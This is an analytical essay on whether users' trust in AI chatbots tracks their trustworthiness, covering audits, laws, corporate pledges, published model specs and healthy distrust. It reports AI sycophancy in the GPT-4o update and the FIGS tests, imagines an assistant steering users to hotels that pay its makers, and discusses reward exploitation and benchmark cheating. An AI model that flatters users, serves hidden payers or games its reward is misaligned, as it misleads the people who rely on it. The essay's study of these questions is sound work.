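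In this example, the company saves money by running the tests only if the chance of being caught skipping them is above 4 percent. If the chance is 10 percent, skipping the tests costs the company €5 million on average, which is more than running them would, so it will run them. If the chance is 1 percent, skipping them costs only €500,000 on average, and the promise means little despite the large penalty.

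The formula suggests that a duty has to meet three conditions to be informative. It has to be specific, because nobody can prove that a company broke a promise to "take accuracy seriously". Somebody independent has to check compliance, because a company has little reason to report itself. And a breach has to cause the company a significant loss. The formula multiplies the chance by the loss, so a weakness in one can offset a strength in the other.

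Some companies would keep the promise anyway because they think it is right. Users usually can't tell these companies from the others, and with good enough controls they don't need to. Like the staff of Potter's frightened employer, they can depend on a company with poor motives until the penalties change. Duenser and Douglas point out that controls can even make a company look less trustworthy, because people credit the controls for its good behaviour. This may lower their opinion of the company, but it gives them little reason to expect worse from its chatbot.

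The duty must also concern the thing the user depends on. A strict rule on data protection does not help the woman find out about a drug interaction. And a company can do everything required of it and still get an answer wrong, because most duties require effort or a procedure rather than a particular result.

A law that binds every developer equally doesn't help a user choose between chatbots. In the lens model, a cue that is the same for every system can't correlate with anything. Such a law may justify trusting all of them more, which improves calibration, but it doesn't improve resolution. A label that only some systems earn could improve both.

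Scharowski and colleagues report that researchers disagree about who should audit AI systems. Outside auditors may not get to see what they need because companies protect trade secrets, but companies rarely publish the results of internal audits. Paris, Moon and Guo (*Don't Trust the Process*, 2026) worry that developers in a race may misrepresent how well their systems perform or exaggerate their commitment to responsible AI, and that restricted access makes this easier.

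Even an honest outside auditor can mislead users if the company chooses which audits to publish. Suppose half of all systems are good, and an auditor passes 90 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. A user who sees that a system has passed can be 82 percent sure it is good. If the company instead hires three such auditors, who make their mistakes independently, and advertises any pass, the user can be only 67 percent sure, because almost every good system gets at least one pass but so do 49 percent of the bad ones. An audit law can prevent this by requiring companies to publish every result, or by letting someone other than the company pick the auditor.

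### Two laws and two promises

The EU AI Act has the strongest penalties among recent measures. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, the kind that most chatbots run on. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

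These rules are less relevant to the woman's painkiller. Developers have to document their models, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. The rules set no minimum for how often a chatbot must be right about medicines. The Act requires "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices, to be accurate, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Even then, they may not cover a general chatbot that answers medical questions. So the Act gives Europeans some reason to think that a developer has looked for catastrophic dangers, but little reason to believe any particular answer. The Commission has also had its powers for only about two months, and a large fine deters companies less if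 they doubt that anyone will impose it.

Illinois has passed an audit law, but the audits don't begin until 2028. Until then, a user can't treat the law as evidence that anyone has audited her chatbot. The law may still help by prompting companies to fix problems before the audits begin, but users can't see whether they have. Once the audits start, their value will depend on what the auditors examine and how freely they can report failures.

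The White House accord of September 2026 has no legal penalties. Six companies signed it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The external auditor is the most promising part, but "internal controls" could mean almost anything. The main consequence of breaking the accord would be embarrassment, which can be expensive for a company that sells to hospitals and banks if the auditor finds the breach and is free to publish it. For now, users can learn very little from the signatures, especially about which of the six companies to prefer, since all of them signed the same accord.

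Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the dangers of more capable models, shows that a specific promise may not last. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in the version that took effect in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

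There is a reasonable case for the change. If one careful company stops while less careful ones continue, the world may be no safer, and a company that keeps a pledge it thinks harmful is not obviously more responsible than one that withdraws it. Anthropic also changed the policy openly, so people who had relied on the pledge could find out. But the pledge mattered most if keeping it became expensive, and the company was free to rewrite it before then. Anyone who relies on a voluntary policy should therefore estimate both the chance that the policy will still say the same thing when it matters and the chance that the company will follow it. If each is 80 percent, the chance of getting what was promised is 64 percent.

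Few users are likely to follow such changes. Someone who trusted Anthropic because of the pledge should have trusted it somewhat less from February, at least on whether it would stop building something dangerous. If she never heard of the revision, her trust did not change.

### Published rules for how a model should behave

Some developers also publish documents describing what they want their models to do, and these relate more closely to the woman's question. The two best known are Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, and OpenAI's *Model Spec*.

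Anthropic and OpenAI both treat users' trust as something a model can lose by pleasing people. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to hold a higher standard of honesty than many people do and avoid even white lies, partly because it is increasingly important that people can trust what AIs say. OpenAI tells its models not to flatter users or agree with them all the time, because sycophancy "erodes trust". This view is hopeful, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described earlier trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, at least at first.

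Anthropic also accepts that people may depend on an AI without checking everything it tells them, as they depend on a good doctor or an encyclopaedia, but only if the source is reliable and their trust is sensitive to how reliable it is. This condition is close to what tracking means. A developer can't meet it through good training alone, because it also depends on what users can find out.

A company has less control over whether its model meets a published standard than over whether it keeps a promise about its own conduct. It can keep a promise of an audit by arranging one, but it can't make its model honest just by deciding to, because it has to train the model and the training may not work. Anthropic uses its constitution in training but warns that Claude may not fit it in every respect, and OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*.

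The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a clear example of the gap between a company's promises and its model's behavior. The version of the *Model Spec* that OpenAI published in February 2025 told its models not to be sycophantic. Two months later, OpenAI released a sycophantic update without requiring a test of whether the model followed that instruction. A user who had read the document and trusted ChatGPT to follow it would have been wrong while the update was in use.

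*FIGS*, the 2026 test of eight recent models, including one from each of these companies, found that the models were still often sycophantic in conversations that invited it. A rule against sycophancy is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't sycophantic. The conversations were chosen to be difficult, so the results don't show how often a model breaks the rule in ordinary use.

Publishing the rule is still useful. When GPT-4o began to flatter people, outsiders could judge its behaviour against OpenAI's own published standard, and OpenAI couldn't reply that the behaviour was intended. Without that standard, users might have argued for weeks about whether the flattery was a fault or a design choice. The document helps make the duty specific, but checks on compliance and consequences for breaches have to come from elsewhere.

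An outside evaluator could provide better evidence by choosing a rule that is easy to test, such as telling users when an answer is uncertain. The evaluator could ask the model several thousand ordinary questions and publish how often it followed the rule. Repeating the test after the developer changed the rule would show whether the text affects the model or only describes what the developer hopes for. If the rate didn't change, the woman could ignore the document and look only at the test results.

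### Manufactured trust

The strongest critics object to the whole effort to raise trust in AI. In *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, Busuioc and Maggetti argue that much research and public debate is about finding "levers" that will do this, often with no attention to whether the systems deserve trust, and that the likely result is "manufactured trust". They are mainly concerned with governments, which increasingly use AI in decisions that people can't opt out of. They want citizens to keep some healthy scepticism because it puts pressure on officials to be fair and open.

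In the Swiss label study, a label raised trust in high-stakes uses of AI by an average of nine points out of a hundred, though it made no AI system better. A company that read the study might conclude that a label is a cheaper way to gain trust than a more accurate model.

People disagree about what "trustworthy" covers. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026) traces the disagreement to four views of trustworthiness: as something to measure, as part of a social contract, as a question of who holds power, and as something people verify in everyday use. A system could do well on one of these views and badly on another. A user who sees "trustworthy AI" on a product will probably assume it refers to whatever she cares about most, which may not be what the certifier checked.

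On the other hand, trust isn't so easy to create. Duenser and Douglas examined 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with ethical principles for AI, 108 of them about transparency and explanations. Many assumed that following the principles would build trust, and where there was evidence, it was unclear when following them did so. Everett and colleagues expect this, because trust comes from the impressions people form and regulations cannot mandate it. The seals that had no general effect are another example. If official assurances often fail to raise trust, empty ones will mislead fewer people, but sound ones will also persuade fewer people to trust systems that deserve it.

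Defenders of labels can reasonably reply that most people have no alternative. Scharowski and colleagues argue that users lack the access and expertise to make sense of technical documents, and so depend on auditors and regulators who can. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) compares the same difficulty to a "market for lemons", economists' term for a market, such as the one for used cars, where buyers can't tell good products from bad. Buyers in such a market won't pay extra for quality, so sellers have little reason to supply it. If that happened with chatbots, healthy scepticism alone would make things worse, because users would distrust careful developers as much as careless ones.

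An auditor can also learn things that no ordinary user can. After four checks, the woman can hardly tell a chatbot that is right 95 percent of the time from one that is right 90 percent of the time. An auditor who asked each one 1,000 medical questions of the kind patients ask would expect about 950 right answers from one and 900 from the other, and would mix them up less than one time in a hundred. The same audit would serve every patient who uses the chatbot. So a person who relies on an institution may be relying on far more evidence than she could ever collect herself, provided that the institution really collected it.

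Critics of manufactured trust mostly have in mind labels that a developer could get without improving its system, while defenders mostly have in mind labels that it would lose if the system got worse. The two kinds can look identical to a user. A user of the hospital's chatbot could ask what was checked, who checked it, whether the check covered the version she is using, and what would happen if the chatbot failed. If she can find the answers in the app or on the hospital's website, the hospital's name gives her good reason to trust the chatbot. If she can't, she knows only that the hospital was willing to put its name on it. That is some evidence, because a hospital has a reputation to lose, but probably not enough for someone who takes blood-pressure tablets.

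## Is it true that only rational factors track trustworthiness?

If a hospital tests its chatbot properly, a patient who simply expects the hospital to do its duty will tend to trust a good chatbot. This counts against the natural assumption that only evidence leads people to trust the systems that deserve it. The argument for that assumption has to be assembled from several authors, none of whom states it in quite this form.

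1. Trust tracks trustworthiness only if it depends on informative cues, meaning cues that vary with how trustworthy a system is. Schlicker and colleagues make this point when they require cues to be relevant.
2. A system's measured performance is informative, as Dorsch and Deroy argue in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (2024).
3. Developers can give a system a warm manner whatever its other qualities. Schlicker and colleagues and Krueger both hold this.
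4. People can believe in duties that nobody has or that nobody keeps. Ryan thinks AI systems can't have duties, and Busuioc and Maggetti worry about efforts to raise trust in systems that may not deserve it.
5. So neither warmth nor a supposed duty is informative.
6. So only rational factors track trustworthiness.

Step 5 doesn't follow from steps 3 and 4. Criminals can forge banknotes, but looking genuine is still good evidence that a banknote is genuine, because forgeries are rare. The value of warmth or a promise as evidence depends on how often it appears without the quality it suggests, and the argument includes no premise about that. The same reasoning would count against evidence of performance, since a model can score well on a benchmark by memorising the answers or by cheating.

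The argument works better as a claim about how hard each cue is to fake. The easiest way to get 1,000 unseen medical questions right is to build a chatbot that knows about medicines. But a developer can add a kind word to a bad chatbot about as easily as to a good one, and can publish a vague promise with almost no effort. So we should expect warmth and vague promises to be poor cues unless something makes them hard or risky to fake.

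### Is reliability enough?

Dorsch and Deroy come closest to defending the claim that only rational factors track trustworthiness. They think it is wrong to call for morally trustworthy AI, because AI can't be morally trustworthy and users wouldn't benefit much if it could.

In their view, a morally trustworthy agent does the right thing for the right reasons. Following the philosopher Allan Gibbard, they distinguish obeying a rule from accepting a norm. To accept a norm, an agent must either feel moved to follow it or understand it as a norm, and they think today's AI can do neither.

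Their argument that it wouldn't help is more relevant to tracking. They discuss the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores telephone reports of child mistreatment to help staff decide whether to investigate. Above a certain score an investigation is compulsory, and below it a staff member called the screener decides. The screener needs to rely on the score when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Suppose a person of perfect character replaced the tool. She might know little about what predicts abuse, and her goodness wouldn't help the screener spot her mistakes. Learning that fear lay behind a score of 15 out of 20 wouldn't help much either, because the screener would still have to find out what caused the fear.

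Dorsch and Deroy would rather have the tool report how reliable each score is and why. For example, it might report that its confidence in a score of 18 would be much lower if a parent had no recent charge for substance abuse. A tool can do this without having morals. They cite Zhang and colleagues (2020) for evidence that such figures help people decide when to rely on an AI system.

This seems right, but one of the figures they suggest wouldn't do the job. They describe the *F1 score* as a measure of a model's confidence in a classification. It actually summarises how well a model does over a whole set of cases, by combining precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that it catches):

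F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 calls concern children in danger, and a tool raises 80 alarms, 60 of them correct. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 score is 0.67. The screener would see the same 0.67 beside every call, which wouldn't help her find the 20 false alarms. She needs a probability specific to each call. Dorsch and Deroy also mention such probabilities, and their argument needs only these.

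They also limit the argument to systems trained on data with known right answers, and they concede that moral trustworthiness matters where there is no track record. In their example, someone lets a partner who has never cut hair give them a haircut. The partner isn't reliable but will take care because they respect how the other person would feel, and this good character is often an adequate substitute for a track record.

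Dorsch and Deroy think this gap needn't arise with the systems they discuss, because developers can test them, but it does arise with general chatbots. Probably nobody has tested the chatbot on the exact question the woman with the bad back asked, with her dose, age and other tablets. If the machine has no character to fill the gap, she may reasonably ask how careful its makers are. Dorsch and Deroy's argument doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the machine itself needn't be moral.

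### Is the claim true by definition?

If anything informative counts as evidence, then a feeling found to correlate with accuracy would count as a rational factor. No discovery could then refute the claim that only rational factors track trustworthiness, and we would learn nothing from it about feelings or duties.

The claim could be false if we classified factors by what leads a user to trust, whether or not it should. Pope (2024) treats trust similarly in *The Conditions of Trust*, where all forms of trust dispose people to rely on someone but differ in the conditions that produce this disposition, which may be inappropriate. For a chatbot, the classification could go as follows.

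- Evidence prompts a user's trust if she would have trusted the chatbot less after seeing worse results, with her feelings and her beliefs about duties unchanged.
- A feeling prompts it if she would have trusted the chatbot less had she liked it less, after the same results.
- A belief about duty prompts it if she would have trusted the chatbot less had she thought that nobody owed her a correct answer, again after the same results.

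The claim implies that when feelings or beliefs about duty change a user's trust, the change doesn't follow any change in trustworthiness. The experiment Jacovi and colleagues outlined could test this if the researchers also identified what prompted each change in trust.

The expert testers' unease about OpenAI's GPT-4o update is a small counterexample, because it was a better guide than the favourable test results. The unease probably came from long experience of how models behave, so a defender of the claim could reply that it was based on evidence. That would also explain why the early users, who had less experience, felt nothing wrong. But unease still prompted the testers' doubts, and they may not have been able to list the evidence behind it. We also don't know how often the same testers feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine, so one success doesn't show that their feelings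 are reliable.

### What a record of accuracy leaves out

Suppose two holiday-booking assistants like the one Manzini and colleagues imagine both get 99 percent of prices and dates right. One recommends the hotel that suits the user best, while the other tends to recommend hotels that pay its makers and cost her an average of €30 a night more. If she checks only prices and dates, she will rate the two equally, however long she keeps checking.

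She could instead record how each recommendation compares with the alternatives, but it would take a long time to find a pattern. If prices at comparable hotels vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of €60 a night, the standard error of the average difference after n bookings is 60/√n. For a €30 gap to be twice the standard error, 2 × 60/√n must equal 30, which gives n = 16. Many people don't book 16 holidays in ten years, and the company could change the assistant at any time.

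She would learn more quickly by finding out who pays the company. Manzini and colleagues point out that users usually know much less than developers about what an assistant is designed to achieve. Information about payments is evidence about how the assistant will behave, so the defender can count it as a rational factor. But the user will probably look for it only if she already thinks an adviser shouldn't take money from the sellers. Her belief about what the assistant's makers owe her therefore helps her decide what to check, though it isn't evidence that they behave well.

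Even a complete record of a system's accuracy can mislead if the system predicts the wrong outcome. The Allegheny tool predicts whether child welfare services will be involved with a family over the long term. According to Dorsch and Deroy, its score tends to rise with the number of allegations, and parents fighting over custody sometimes report each other repeatedly. If services do tend to get involved with such families, the tool could predict this correctly and still be wrong about whether the child is in danger. To find this mistake, someone has to ask whether the tool predicts the right outcome, because more data on its accuracy wouldn't reveal it.

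### Healthy distrust

Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* that a system can meet every technical requirement and still give people good reason to distrust it. They imagine a health insurer that uses AI to estimate people's risk of future illness, and raises their premiums or refuses to cover them based on the estimates. Independent agencies have certified the system. Paaßen and colleagues suggest three reasons why a customer might still be right to distrust it: the insurer makes more money if it overestimates risks, the customer can't see how the system works, and perhaps no machine should make such decisions.

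The example is a good one, partly because greater accuracy might not help the customer. If she is in the early stages of an expensive illness, a more accurate system is more likely to make her lose her insurance. The system is reliable, but not at doing what she wants. Dorsch and Deroy make the related point that an immoral person's reliability can become a reason not to trust them.

A defender of the tracking claim can accept most of this, because a customer who distrusts the system over the insurer's incentives is predicting from evidence. But incentives are only a rough guide, and Paaßen and colleagues think her distrust may be justified even if the insurer doesn't overestimate anyone's risk. In that case her distrust is reasonable but mistaken on this point.

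The objection that no machine should make such decisions is different, because she could hold it while agreeing that every estimate is correct and every premium fair. It concerns whether the insurer is entitled to use the system on her. No measure of the system's performance can answer that, so a company that replies with an accuracy figure has misunderstood the objection. The tracking claim is about whether people trust systems that will do what they want, so it can be true without settling whether the insurer is entitled to use this one.

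Paaßen and colleagues observe that anyone who distrusts one thing has to trust another. A doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis trusts her own experience, and a computer scientist who knows no medicine may doubt it because he notices a flaw in the image. Most people have neither kind of knowledge, and some have employers who require them to use a system they distrust. Paaßen and colleagues also cite work by Mayo (2024) suggesting that a distrustful frame of mind makes people better at resisting false information but more likely to reject true information. So general wariness doesn't make trust track trustworthiness, and they admit it may delay the use of good systems.

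### Letting somebody else check

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that trust lets people use more information than they could gather themselves. A person who trusts an institution may therefore do better than one who relies only on her own evidence.

Suppose half of all medical chatbots are good, with 95 percent of their answers right, and half are poor, with 80 percent right. One user checks four of a chatbot's answers and trusts it if all four are right. Good chatbots pass this test 81 percent of the time and poor ones 41 percent, so a chatbot that she trusts has a 67 percent chance of being good. Another user checks nothing and trusts any chatbot that carries a hospital's name, because she thinks hospitals owe patients good advice. If hospitals put their names on 90 percent of the good chatbots and 10 percent of the poor ones, a chatbot that she trusts has a 90 percent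 chance of being good.

To match her, the first user would have to demand 13 right answers in a row. The first user would then also reject 49 percent of the good chatbots, because even a good one sometimes makes mistakes.

The defender's best reply is that the second user's trust still succeeds because of evidence, since hospitals test the chatbots and she benefits from the results. This correctly explains why her trust is well placed. But her trust comes from a belief about duty, and she may know nothing about the tests. The case therefore refutes the version of the claim that could be false.

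However, her trust tracks the quality of the chatbots only as long as hospitals keep testing them, and she wouldn't notice if they stopped. If some hospitals test in this way and the rest put their names on any chatbot, her method beats the four checks only if at least about three in five test. If none did, a chatbot she trusted would be no more likely to be good than one picked at random. For her trust to track the hospitals' diligence too, she would need some of the information that makes an audit worth relying on, such as who does the checking and what happens after a failure.

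Some philosophers wouldn't call her attitude trust. Manzini and colleagues describe a view on which people who rely on professional rules and regulations, without any belief about the other party's motives, have *confidence*, or "assured reliance". On this view, good rules reduce the need for trust. Whatever we call her attitude, a belief about duty still makes her willing to take a tablet on the chatbot's advice.

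### Can trust make a system more trustworthy?

When one person trusts another, that trust sometimes makes the other person reliable. The philosopher Philip Pettit called this "the cunning of trust" in a 1995 paper, and explained how it works in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet* (2004).

1. One person openly relies on another, who knows it.
2. This shows the second person that the first thinks well of him, and shows it more convincingly than words because she is taking a risk.
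3. Most people want others to think well of them.
4. He will lose her good opinion if he lets her down, and perhaps the good opinion of anyone who was watching.
5. So he now has a reason to prove reliable that he didn't have before.

He needn't be especially loyal or kind for this to work, as long as he cares what people think of him.

Suppose a man asks his neighbour for a loan. She would gain 1 if he repaid it and lose 4 if he didn't, so by Coleman's rule she should lend only if the chance of repayment is above 80 percent. He repays 70 percent of his debts to companies, but would repay 90 percent of loans from people who openly trusted him. If she went by his record with companies, she would refuse a loan worth making.

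The defender can reply that she should have used the 90 percent figure, which also rests on evidence. That is true if she knows the figure. But often nobody can know how a person will respond to trust until somebody trusts him, so waiting for evidence would prevent the evidence from appearing. Here trustworthiness follows trust, so this isn't strictly a case of tracking either, but the two still end up matching in a way that doesn't depend on a good track record.

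It is hard to see how the woman's trust could affect her chatbot in this way. Pettit argues that the mechanism fails even between people who know each other only through the internet, because their real identities are hidden. The woman can tell the chatbot that she is going to act on its answer. But if it doesn't want her good opinion, it has nothing to lose by letting her down.

Chen proposes building a substitute for that desire. Developers would use reinforcement learning and include people's esteem for the system in its reward. In Chen's example, lenders and third parties, such as economists and government agencies, rate a credit-scoring AI system as guests rate hotels. Ratings from well-regarded raters count for more. Alternatively, the system could learn what to value by observing a trustworthy credit scorer that isn't an AI.

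The GPT-4o update gives some reason to doubt that this would work, since the thumbs-up ratings that apparently helped to make it sycophantic were a simple kind of esteem. Ratings encourage reliability only if the raters can recognise it. Chen's lenders would wait months or years to learn whether borrowers repaid, and would never learn whether the applicants they turned away would have done so. Where raters know the right answers, developers could reward those answers directly. Chen also doesn't list borrowers among the raters, so the system might learn to please lenders at the borrowers' expense. Chen acknowledges that a system may exploit weaknesses in its reward, but replies that this problem affects all AI research and is no reason to dismiss the idea.

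Even if the training worked, it would produce a chatbot that was equally reliable for everyone, whereas in Pettit's account one person's trust changes how the other treats her. Researchers could look for a similar effect by asking a chatbot the same medical questions with and without a statement that the user will act on its answer alone. The chatbot might be more careful when given the statement, but the user could get that benefit by saying what was at stake, whether or not she trusted it.

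The cunning of trust is more likely to work on the people behind the chatbot. Chen's more cautious alternative is to direct trust at the whole "AI ecosystem" of companies, researchers and users, in the hope that they will live up to it. Hospitals and companies care about their reputations, but Pettit's mechanism depends on the risk of losing someone's good opinion. If users would keep trusting a company after its chatbot had failed them, or would never hear about the failures, their trust gives the company no extra reason to be careful. So this kind of trust also works only if someone is checking and can make the results known.

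### A narrower claim

The claim that only rational factors track trustworthiness is false if "rational" describes what prompts the user's trust. The following version is easier to defend:

*A user's feelings about a chatbot, and her beliefs about what anyone owes her, track its trustworthiness only if they depend on somebody's evidence about how it behaves.*

The evidence may be the user's own, like the experience behind the expert testers' unease, or it may belong to a hospital that withdraws its name from bad chatbots. It has to cover whose interests the chatbot serves as well as how often it is right. Evidence doesn't guarantee that trust will track trustworthiness, because people can misread it. For example, they may assume an explanation is correct because it is long.

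The narrower claim isn't true by definition. Suppose a training method made chatbots more honest and, as a side effect, gave them a recognisable manner that developers couldn't produce in any other way. Users who liked that manner would trust honest chatbots more, without having checked whether they were honest. No such manner is known, and developers would have a strong incentive to imitate it, but one is possible.

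The claim also fails, at least in part, when the user wants a feeling from the chatbot. A lonely man who talks to a chatbot for comfort can tell for himself whether it comforts him, and his trust that it will do so again can rise and fall with how well it does. His feelings are a much worse guide to whether the conversations are good for him in the long run, because a chatbot that always took his side might comfort him just as well.
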